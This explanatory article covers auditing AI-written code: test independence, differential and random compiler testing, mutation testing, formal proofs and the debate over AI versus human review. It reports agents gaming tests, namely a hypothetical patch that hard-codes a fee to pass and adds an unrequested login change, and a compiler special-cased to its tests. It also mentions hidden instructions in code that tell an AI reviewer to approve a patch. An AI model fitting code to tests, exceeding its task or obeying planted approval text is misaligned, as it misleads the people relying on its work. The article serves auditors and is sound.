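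A test program's exit code can also be misleading. In another of the eleven systems, a test for a poker program printed a failure message but exited with the code that signals success. The system's checker read only the exit code and accepted the translation.

### Why the tests need an independent source

An agent that can run the project's tests may adjust its code until they pass. Held-out tests prevent this, but someone who knows what the program should do has to write them, and they miss any case that person did not think of. They also lose their value if the agent can run them repeatedly. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) found that a failing test's error message could contain the expected answer. Fawcett has since withdrawn other claims in it, but not this one.

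The easiest way to get more tests is to ask the agent that wrote the code, but if the agent misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes an empty search should return every record will write code that does so and a test that expects it, and the test will pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests that five models wrote with and without faulty code in the conversation. They collected wrong solutions to short programming tasks, leaving out any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and had the models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone.

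Writing more tests did not help. With one prompting method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests after seeing the code, but they caught fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the descriptions alone. Under nearly every method, the tests ran over 90% of the code's lines on average, so the difference probably came from the tests' expected answers. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, "false", after seeing buggy code, but required "true" after seeing the correct code.

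Konstantinou and colleagues had the same models write tests with and without seeing the code, so hiding it helped even without a different model. This precaution takes little effort, but the tests written without the code still missed three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received a description of the correct behavior and inputs known to trigger the faults. Auditors should therefore take the expected answers from the requirements, a trusted program or a person who knows what the software is for.

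### How well models' tests judge patches

Useful tests must reject incorrect patches and accept correct ones. *SWEPatchTest*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how well AI agents write tests that do both. In each of its 619 tasks, an agent receives a bug report and the faulty code and writes tests for the fix. The benchmark then runs those tests on the faulty code, the reference patch and an average of 133 other patches per task. Of these 82,579 other patches, 27,749 are correct and 54,830 are incorrect.

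| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The results in the last column are better than they look, because a single wrong verdict fails the whole task. Even tests that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 133 right on only about 26% of tasks. The benchmark's builders removed tasks that models found easy, which also lowers the scores.

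The other columns are more useful to an auditor. If half of a set of patches are correct and GPT-5.6 Sol writes the tests, about 81% of the patches that pass will be correct, but so will about 36% of those that fail. Passing these tests is therefore moderately good evidence that a patch is correct, while failing them is only a reason to look more closely.

Some of the models' errors are disagreements with the official tests, which determine whether a patch counts as correct. In one task, the web server Caddy would not start if its default setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses, although the official tests check it. Its tests also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require. The bug report mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting.

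### Comparing the code with a trusted program

In differential testing, an auditor runs the code under audit and a trusted program on the same inputs, then investigates any difference in their output. This saves the auditor from working out the expected answers by hand. For the empty-search fix, the old version can serve as the trusted program on ordinary searches, because those had to keep working as before.

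*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* uses this method, with the original C as the trusted program. It reports 160 defects across the eleven systems. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of these, the check as released never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would have revealed a defect.

Differential testing misses any fault that both programs share. For example, *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) points out that comparing two modes of the same compiler will not reveal a bug in a part that both modes use.

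If no trusted program exists, the auditor could have another agent write a second version. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested how independent such versions are. They collected 48 programs that agents had written from the same missile-defense specification, using various models and three programming languages, and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many had made the same mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

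A second version is still useful. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement with an established program that other people wrote.

### Regehr's audit of Anthropic's C compiler

Differential testing is more powerful when a program generates the inputs, because the program can produce thousands of combinations that nobody would think to write. The generator must produce valid inputs, and the tester needs a way to judge each result. The compiler researcher John Regehr (2026) used this method in March 2026 to audit the C compiler that Anthropic's agents had written.

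Regehr's research group created Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. Earlier tests of Anthropic's compiler, posted on GitHub, found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning that it reported no problem but produced a program that did the wrong thing. Yet the compiler had passed 99% of the tests in most fixed test suites.

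The two tools identify wrong answers in different ways. YARPGen tracks the value of every variable as it writes a program, so it can predict what the program should print. Csmith can't predict the output, so its programs print a checksum, a number calculated from their final variables, and the tester compares the checksums produced with different compilers (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a third compiler can help show which. Both tools avoid code whose behavior the C standard leaves undefined, because correct compilers may disagree about it.

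Checking one compiler against another works only if the two rarely make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a program generated by Csmith, but the agent-written programs that Ron and colleagues studied did sometimes give the same wrong answer as each other.

Regehr started with YARPGen and repeated the following loop:

1. YARPGen generated programs until Anthropic's compiler miscompiled one.
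2. A tool called C-Vise removed pieces of that program for as long as the error remained, usually leaving a few lines.
3. Regehr gave the short program to OpenAI's Codex and asked it to fix the compiler and add a test for the bug.
4. If the fix appeared to work, Regehr ran YARPGen again.

Shrinking a test program makes a bug much easier to find, but it also changes what the program should print. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) therefore recommends comparing the outputs from different compilers, even though YARPGen can predict the original program's output. Regehr's audit used the established compilers GCC and LLVM as references.

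One of the shortened programs stores 3,357,492,005 in a variable, divides it by 3 and drops the fraction, which leaves 1,119,164,001. It then combines this number bit by bit with a variable that contains zero, which changes nothing, and prints the result. The program should print 1119164001, but it printed something else when compiled with Anthropic's compiler.

The starting number is a clue to the cause. A 32-bit variable can hold numbers up to 4,294,967,295 if it never has to be negative, but only up to 2,147,483,647 if it can be negative. The compiler had a shortcut for division that was safe only within the smaller range, and it wrongly applied the shortcut to larger numbers. Regehr doesn't say which bug affected which program, but this one is consistent with the starting number. Most of the other bugs also involved confusion about the size or sign of a number.

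Codex went badly wrong once, when shrinking a program had left it with undefined behavior, and Regehr noticed and discarded that work. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith and found none in another 200,000 or so programs.

The Csmith result is more convincing than the YARPGen result. Regehr had found the bugs with YARPGen, so a clean YARPGen run might have meant only that Codex had fixed the compiler for the kinds of programs YARPGen generates. Csmith played no part in guiding the repairs, and before them about 14% of its programs had exposed compiler errors. As Regehr notes, the compiler could have been so specialized for its original tests that no small set of fixes would have made it handle other code.

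These results apply to Regehr's repaired copy, not to the compiler that Anthropic published, and they cover only its behavior. Regehr wrote that he did not know whether the fixes were good in any sense beyond seeming to work, and added, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." His audit therefore gives no evidence about whether a person could maintain the code.

### What 200,000 clean tests establish

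A simple calculation shows how much a clean run proves. If a program fails on a share *p* of random inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failure is (1 − *p*)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests find no failures, the failure rate on inputs of the same kind is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 200,000 tests, the limit is 0.0015%, or about one program in 67,000. Yang and colleagues report that about 10% of Csmith programs seem never to finish. If those don't count as tests, the limit rises to about one in 60,000.

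A program's failure rate could be much higher if it has passed only a small number of tests. All 48 programs that Ron and colleagues studied had first passed 200 random tests, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on their failure rates. The worst program then failed on 10,469 of a million inputs, or about 1%. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about 12% of the time.

The 3/*n* limit also requires new tests. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports on another compiler that agents built, which miscompiled six of 100 Csmith programs and compiled all six correctly after repairs. This shows that the repairs fixed known failures, but rerunning the same 100 programs can't support the limit.

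Most importantly, the limit covers only the kind of input the generator produces. One of the eleven translation systems produced a file compressor in Rust that, according to its developers, passed a million random tests on inputs of at least 10 characters. On an empty input, the original writes a short block of data and the translation writes nothing. A program can therefore fail every time on an empty input even if its failure rate on longer inputs is below 3 in a million.

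Csmith and YARPGen have gaps of this kind too. Yang and colleagues reported in 2011 that Csmith did not generate features such as text strings, decimal arithmetic or functions that call themselves. Livinskii and colleagues warn that a generator eventually stops finding bugs because of its own biases, not because the compiler has none left. After Csmith had nearly stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more.

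Both generators also produce only valid programs, so they can't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that Anthropic's compiler often accepts invalid programs. For example, it accepted arithmetic on whole data structures, an error that the C standard requires a compiler to report. The compiler also contained code for an optimization that it did not perform in a few tests. Comparing outputs would also miss this, because skipping an optimization makes a program slower without changing its output.

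Ranking compilers by such tests can mislead. In 2011 experiments by Yang and colleagues, the widely used GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled 0.0054% of a million Csmith programs. At that rate, it would fail on about 11 of 200,000 programs, while Regehr's repaired copy of Anthropic's compiler failed on none. But GCC does far more to make programs run fast, and Regehr says that most bugs random testing finds in such compilers are in their optimizers. His copy of Anthropic's compiler does little optimization, so there are fewer opportunities for those bugs.

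### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults by adding small ones to the code and counting how many the tests catch. In the search program, an auditor might reverse the check for an empty term or change the returned 0 to a 1. If every test still passes, the tests don't cover that behavior.

The method requires working code, a tool that plants faults in it, and enough computer time to rerun the tests for each fault. Someone may also have to review the faults that the tests missed, because some changes don't affect what the program does.

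*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* checks its own tests with mutation testing, which plants faults in code to see how many the tests catch. The tests caught 91% of the planted faults for one translation system but only 20% for another, which had rewritten standard command-line tools. Most of the faults missed in the second case were in code that the test inputs never reached. The tests therefore probably missed real defects in those tools beyond the nine they found, but planted faults differ too much from real ones to estimate how many. Of the 34 translation systems the study surveyed, only one had a checker that had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

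A high mutation score does not prove that the expected answers are right. If a test requires the buggy answer, it will catch planted faults that change that answer, and it will also fail when somebody fixes the bug.

### Analyzing code without running it

Static analysis tools, including Semgrep, flag suspicious patterns in source code, such as an unused variable or an access past the end of a list. They need no test inputs and finish quickly, so most of the effort goes into sorting through the warnings. They can check code that the tests never run. But they generally can't detect that a program calculates the wrong price, because they aren't given the correct one.

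*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of tool on 8,918 C++ programs, some written by people and the rest by three open-weight models for the same contest problems. One static analyzer flagged 33% to 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones, mostly for minor quality problems. Sanitizers, which check for errors such as invalid memory access while a program runs, found errors in 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human ones. An audit that used only the static analyzer would have missed this difference. The models are too old for these rates to describe current ones.

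The third kind of tool was a bounded model checker, which searches for any input that could cause an error within a limited number of steps. Among programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but only 120 were on both lists.

The tools disagree partly because sanitizers check only what happens on the test inputs, while the model checker considers every input, including some that the contest rules exclude. In one program, the model checker reported an overflow for a large negative number that the program would never receive. In another, a counter overflowed after about two billion loop repetitions. The model checker missed this because it followed each loop only ten times, but the sanitizers caught it on three of eight test inputs.

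### Proving properties formally

A formal proof can cover every possible input, including those no input generator would produce. It requires an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do and a machine-checked argument that the code does it, so it usually takes more work to set up than any other method.

The strongest evidence for the value of formal verification comes from CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that much of it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing its 2011 development version with Csmith and found no miscompilations, though they had found some in every other compiler they tested.

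Earlier versions of CompCert had bugs, but in places the proofs did not cover. Six were in an unverified part of the compiler. Two others arose because the mathematical description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the proof allowed instructions that the processor could not run. Another tool caught these instructions before they reached a finished program.

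A proof can also succeed without checking anything. VERT, one of the eleven translation systems, used a bounded model checker to compare its Rust with a reference version of the C code. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* reports that the checker did not reach the comparison in any of the 90 recorded passes. One of the approved functions should calculate *n*(2*n* − 1) but calculates *n*², so for *n* = 3 it returns 9 rather than 15. The checker covered only *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, where the two formulas agree, so it would have missed the error even if it had reached the comparison.

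Auditors can guard against such empty proofs by planting a fault and confirming that the proof then fails. But this check won't reveal a mistake in the statement being proved. A proof about the empty-search fix would need an exact definition of "print no results", and if that definition allowed the program to hide a missing database, a program that did so could still be proved correct.

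## Why reviewers should read the code, and the case against

Tests and proofs check a program against what somebody wrote down in advance. A person who reads the code can also notice problems that nobody thought to check for. But agents now write code faster than people can read it, so some researchers and companies argue that agents should do most of the reading too.

### A patch that passes its test

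Suppose an online shop asks an agent to let customers cancel an order. The refund should be the order's total minus a 10% fee. The test places a $50 order, cancels it as the same customer, and expects a status of "cancelled" and a refund of $45. The agent submits this patch, in which a minus sign marks a line it removes and a plus sign marks a line it adds:

```diff
-SESSION_MINUTES = 30
+SESSION_MINUTES = 600
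+
+def cancel_order(user, order_id):
+    order = find_order(order_id)
+    order.status = "cancelled"
+    return order.total - 5
```

The test passes, but a reader who knows the shop's code would find five faults:

- The fee fits only the test. The code always subtracts $5, which is 10% of $50, so a customer who cancels a $200 order gets $195 instead of $180.
- Nothing checks who placed the order. The function receives the user's identity and never uses it, so anyone who guesses an order number can cancel a stranger's order.
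- The patch includes a change that nobody requested. Customers now stay logged in for ten hours instead of 30 minutes, which is risky on a shared computer.
- The shop already has a function that calculates this fee for orders cancelled by phone, and the patch ignores it.
- If the shop changes its fee, somebody will have to find and edit each copy.

Two more tests, one with a $200 order and one with a second customer, would catch the first two faults. A static analysis tool might warn that the function never uses `user`, but it wouldn't detect the missing permission check. The duplicated fee is harder to catch by running the code. If the agent had calculated 10% correctly, both copies would give the same refund until somebody changed one.

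A current AI model could probably find most of these faults, so reading the code does not necessarily require human reviewers.

### Lattner reads the C compiler

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the source code, design documents and history of the compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he calls it a competent textbook implementation, like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

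The first major commit laid out the basic architecture, which followed the classic design. Many of the internal names would be familiar to anyone who had worked on LLVM, the project that includes Clang. Lattner concluded that the model had been trained on LLVM and GCC and had effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't consider this cheating, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But he saw nothing new in the design, which someone who only ran the compiler could not have known. The compiler is therefore better evidence that agents can assemble known techniques into a large system than that they can invent a design.

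Lattner also lists flaws that he thinks came from trying to pass the tests. One is in the optimizer, the part that makes compiled programs run faster. Compilers usually optimize an intermediate form of the program, which is easier to analyze than the final instructions. This one reads back its own finished assembly code (the processor's instructions written as text) and optimizes that. Users would notice only that their programs were slow, but a programmer who wanted to add serious optimizations might have to rebuild the optimizer first.

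Lattner considers the compiler's handling of system headers its most serious flaw. C programs load these files, which describe what the operating system provides and are much messier than ordinary code. The compiler appeared not to read them. Instead, its own code contained the parts its tests needed. This is the same problem as the shop's $5 fee, on a larger scale. Lattner predicted that the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite, and added that its bug reports seemed to confirm this.

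Regehr's random tests a month later suggest that, after a few repairs, much of the compiler did generalize. But the generated programs probably use very little from system headers, so they hardly test Lattner's main complaint. An auditor who had read the code would know to test that complaint better by compiling ordinary programs that need headers the original suites never used.

### Faults in patches that had already passed

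In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that tests had missed in ordinary bug fixes. An agent using GPT-5.5 wrote a patch for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then reviewed each of its own patches using a guide to checking assumptions and tracing what the code would do. The instructions barred it from running tests, so it had to rely on reading the code.

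The patches for 405 tasks passed the benchmark's tests both before and after the review. The agent changed 86 of these patches during the review, and the researchers classified 60 of the changes as responses to possible faults in the original patch. They rated nine of these possible faults as high severity, 21 as medium and 30 as low.

Added tests had confirmed three of the 60, meaning the original patch failed the new test and the reviewed patch passed it. One involved how Sphinx displays a list-like value with one item. Python writes such a value as (1,), and without the comma it is just the number 1.

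For another nine, the records described a check that involved running code. The researchers repeated those checks and confirmed six as faults in behavior that the bug report or documentation supported. That brings the total to nine confirmed faults, or 2.2% of the 405 passing patches. If all 60 were real, the share would be 14.8%. Most of the others rest only on someone's reading of the code, and the review may also have missed faults.

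Reviewing code without running it can introduce errors. On two tasks, the review broke a patch that had passed. In one case, the agent added a check that used a variable before giving it a value, an error that a single test run would have exposed. The review also repaired eight patches that had failed, but a split of eight to two could easily be due to chance.

The study had no comparison group for these 500 tasks, so it can't show whether the guide helped. In a separate comparison on 44 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, 33 of the original patches passed the tests, as did 33 after a guided review and 32 after an ordinary one. Review barely changed the test scores, as we would expect if the tests can't detect many of the faults it finds.

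### The case against human review

The reviewer in that study was an agent. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most reviewing. Monperrus grants that people review code for good reasons, including finding defects, enforcing a consistent style and spreading knowledge through a team, but he argues that agents can now do each of these more cheaply.

His best argument is that if agents multiply the amount of code and people must still approve all of it, the queue will grow until review limits what a team can deliver. Developers at large organizations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a patch often waits more than a day for a response. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read a million lines, which is about the size of the Bun port that agents wrote in 11 days.

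Monperrus also argues that human approval of agents' code gives false assurance. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so a tired reviewer approves it without examining it closely. An agent can check a patch against the whole file, the test suite and the project's history, and it works equally carefully at any hour. Human verdicts are also inconsistent. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had previously merged.

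He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code that a named person must legally take responsibility for. He also makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. So he and a cautious engineering manager might agree about a payment system and disagree mainly about routine bug fixes.

Monperrus's evidence for his claim about agents' ability is weaker than his argument about volume. He presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench, where he says leading agents solve more than 80% of tasks. Those scores include the grading errors that auditors have found. They also measure a different skill, because an agent on SWE-bench starts from a report that something is wrong, while a reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has reported. The studies of automated review that he cites date from 2022 to 2024,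 before current coding agents, so they may well understate what agents can do now, but they can't establish his claim.

Monperrus's evidence against human reviewers is also old, and some of it supports keeping them. A 2015 paper from Microsoft concluded that code reviews do not find bugs, or at least not deep logic errors. But according to Monperrus's own summary, the paper also found that reviews are mainly valuable for making code easier to maintain and sharing knowledge. This fits with METR's maintainers rejecting many working patches because the code was poor.

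Some of his replies to objections need more support. He says that design belongs in planning documents and design meetings, not in the review of each patch. But an instruction to reuse the shop's fee function doesn't help unless somebody checks that a patch follows it. He also recommends having several agents review the same code to reduce missed bugs. That should help, but his own study with Ron and Baudry found that agents often make the same mistakes, which makes extra reviewers less useful.

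He concedes that agents have one weakness that people don't. An attacker can hide an instruction to approve the patch in a comment or other text in the code, where an AI reviewer will read it, and nobody has a complete defense against this.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

Whether agents can replace human reviewers depends on how many faults they find and how many of their warnings are false. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes a test of this that GitHub released in October 2026. The test gives an AI reviewer real pull requests and compares its comments with an answer key that lists the genuine problems in each one. GitHub compiled the key from several sources.

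One criticism is that Copilot, GitHub's own product, supplied 45% of that key. This could favor Copilot and any reviewer that resembles it. Suppose two reviewers each find half of the problems that came from other sources. If one also finds half of Copilot's, it scores 50%. If the other finds 80% of Copilot's because it works in a similar way, it scores

0.55 × 50% + 0.45 × 80% = 63.5%,

although it is no better on the independent problems. A key can also include only the problems that somebody found, so even a perfect score would not mean that a reviewer had caught everything.

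GitHub used ReviewBench, a benchmark of 219 pull requests, to test whether several AI reviewers are better than one. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review. The best arrangement with a single model caught 61.3%. If the pull requests contain about one critical bug each, the standard error of each figure is roughly 3 points, so some of the difference may be chance.

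The gain from a second reviewer also shows that a single AI review is not a fixed verdict. Monperrus calls agents' reviews deterministic, but separate runs of the same model can find different bugs. GitHub now sells three levels of review that make use of this:

| Level | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, with a vote on each finding | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
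| Balanced | Three, and one more to check their findings | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | Eight, and one more to check and combine their findings | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

GitHub measured its own product, and the levels reviewed different code. Lite and Balanced ran on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, while Max ran on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. Even Balanced, which had the highest share of comments that pointed to a real issue, reached only 75%.

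Voting removes false alarms, but it also removes reports of subtle bugs. If four reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a bug, there is a 59% chance that at least one notices it, but only an 18% chance that at least two do. Requiring two votes makes little difference for an obvious bug that each reviewer notices 80% of the time, because at least two will notice it 97% of the time.

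A harder test gave much lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that had introduced them, then had AI systems review those pull requests. The best systems found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the bugs, but 78% of its comments were useful in some way, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would have thought it a good reviewer.

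Catching a third of these bugs is better than it sounds, because the projects had merged all of these pull requests, so any people who reviewed them had missed the bugs. The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.2, so current models would probably do better. Even so, a reviewer that misses two-thirds of such bugs can't be the only check, and Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge.

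People also use AI reviewers' suggestions less often than human reviewers' suggestions. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from people. The gap doesn't show that the agents' suggestions were worse, because developers may ignore a machine more readily than a colleague. But the agents' adopted suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. More than 95% of agents' comments concerned defects or improvements, while people also asked how the code worked, discussed its tests and passed on knowledge.

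AI reviewers can also leave people with a lot of checking. Pogorelec describes a study by the security company Forescout in which automated analysis found 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software in about 10 hours. Researchers then spent about 80 hours checking them and confirmed 99.

### How teams review agents' code now

LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe and published the results in November (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

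CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. It benefits from the impression that human reviewers can't cope and that agents should not check their own work. The answers are also opinions, and a developer's confidence about a patch may not match how well they understand it.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But when asked how well they understood it, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. This gives some support to Monperrus's claim that human approval is often a formality. A reviewer who grasped only the intent of the shop's patch would see a function that cancels an order and returns a refund, and might approve it.

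Size is part of the problem, since 67% of respondents said that pull requests had grown. Lack of context is another part, with only 18% saying that reviewers regularly know enough to judge how a change affects the overall design and how far a failure would spread.

Public records suggest that agents already do much of the reviewing in open source. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* uses 2025 GitHub data on pull requests that agents opened in popular projects. Among the 12,975 that had a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 7,625 (59%), people alone reviewed 1,316 (10%), and both reviewed the other 4,034 (31%). Over a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Some maintainers read patches without leaving a comment, so people probably looked at more patches than the records show.

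### Full reading, sampling or automated review

Reading a patch is worth the cost if it prevents a larger loss on average. Let *p* be the chance that a serious fault remains after testing, *d* the chance that a reader finds it, *L* the loss if it reaches users, and *r* the cost of reading. Reading pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose reading a patch costs $100 of an engineer's time, the engineer finds half of the faults, and 5% of patches that pass the tests contain a serious one. Reading is worthwhile if such a fault would cost more than $4,000. If the tests are weaker and 20% of passing patches contain a serious fault, the threshold falls to $1,000. A fault costs less if the change can be undone quickly, because it has less time to do damage.

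A wording change on a help page is well below both thresholds, so automated review is enough. A change that deletes old customer records is different, because nobody can undo it without a backup. If a mistake would cost $500,000, reading the code is worthwhile even if only one such patch in 1,000 is faulty. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the affected area should review changes to payments, permissions, database structure and interfaces that other programs rely on, regardless of who wrote the code.

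If an AI reviewer runs first and catches 60% of the faults, and the author fixes them, the share of faulty patches falls from 5% to 2%, and the threshold for human reading rises from $4,000 to $10,000. This assumes that the human reviewer still finds half of the remaining faults. Someone who tends to miss the same faults as the AI reviewer will find fewer, while someone who knows an unwritten requirement may find more.

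The formula leaves out what people learn by reading the code and the problems caused by poor design, which may not appear for years. Code that people will maintain for a decade therefore deserves more reading than a script that will run once. A project's rules may also require a person to be involved, whatever the formula's result. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result.

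Sampling suits large numbers of low-risk patches. If a team reads 60 patches chosen at random from 1,000 and finds no serious faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% have one. Almost 50 patches could still be faulty, so sampling doesn't protect against any particular bad patch. It is more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent or an AI reviewer with that kind of work. Evaluators can also sample patches that passed a benchmark to estimate how many were wrongly accepted. The sample has to be random, because reading only suspicious patches finds more faults but gives no estimate of how common they are.

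For a very large change such as the Bun port, reviewers can combine these approaches. They could read all the code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the blocks marked unsafe that handle outside input, plus a random sample of the rest.

CodeRabbit bases its own rule partly on each engineer's record. Gill said most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. If someone releases risky changes without requesting a review, a human reviews that person's changes until their record improves. A rule like this depends on knowing which faults reached users, but only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations track them.
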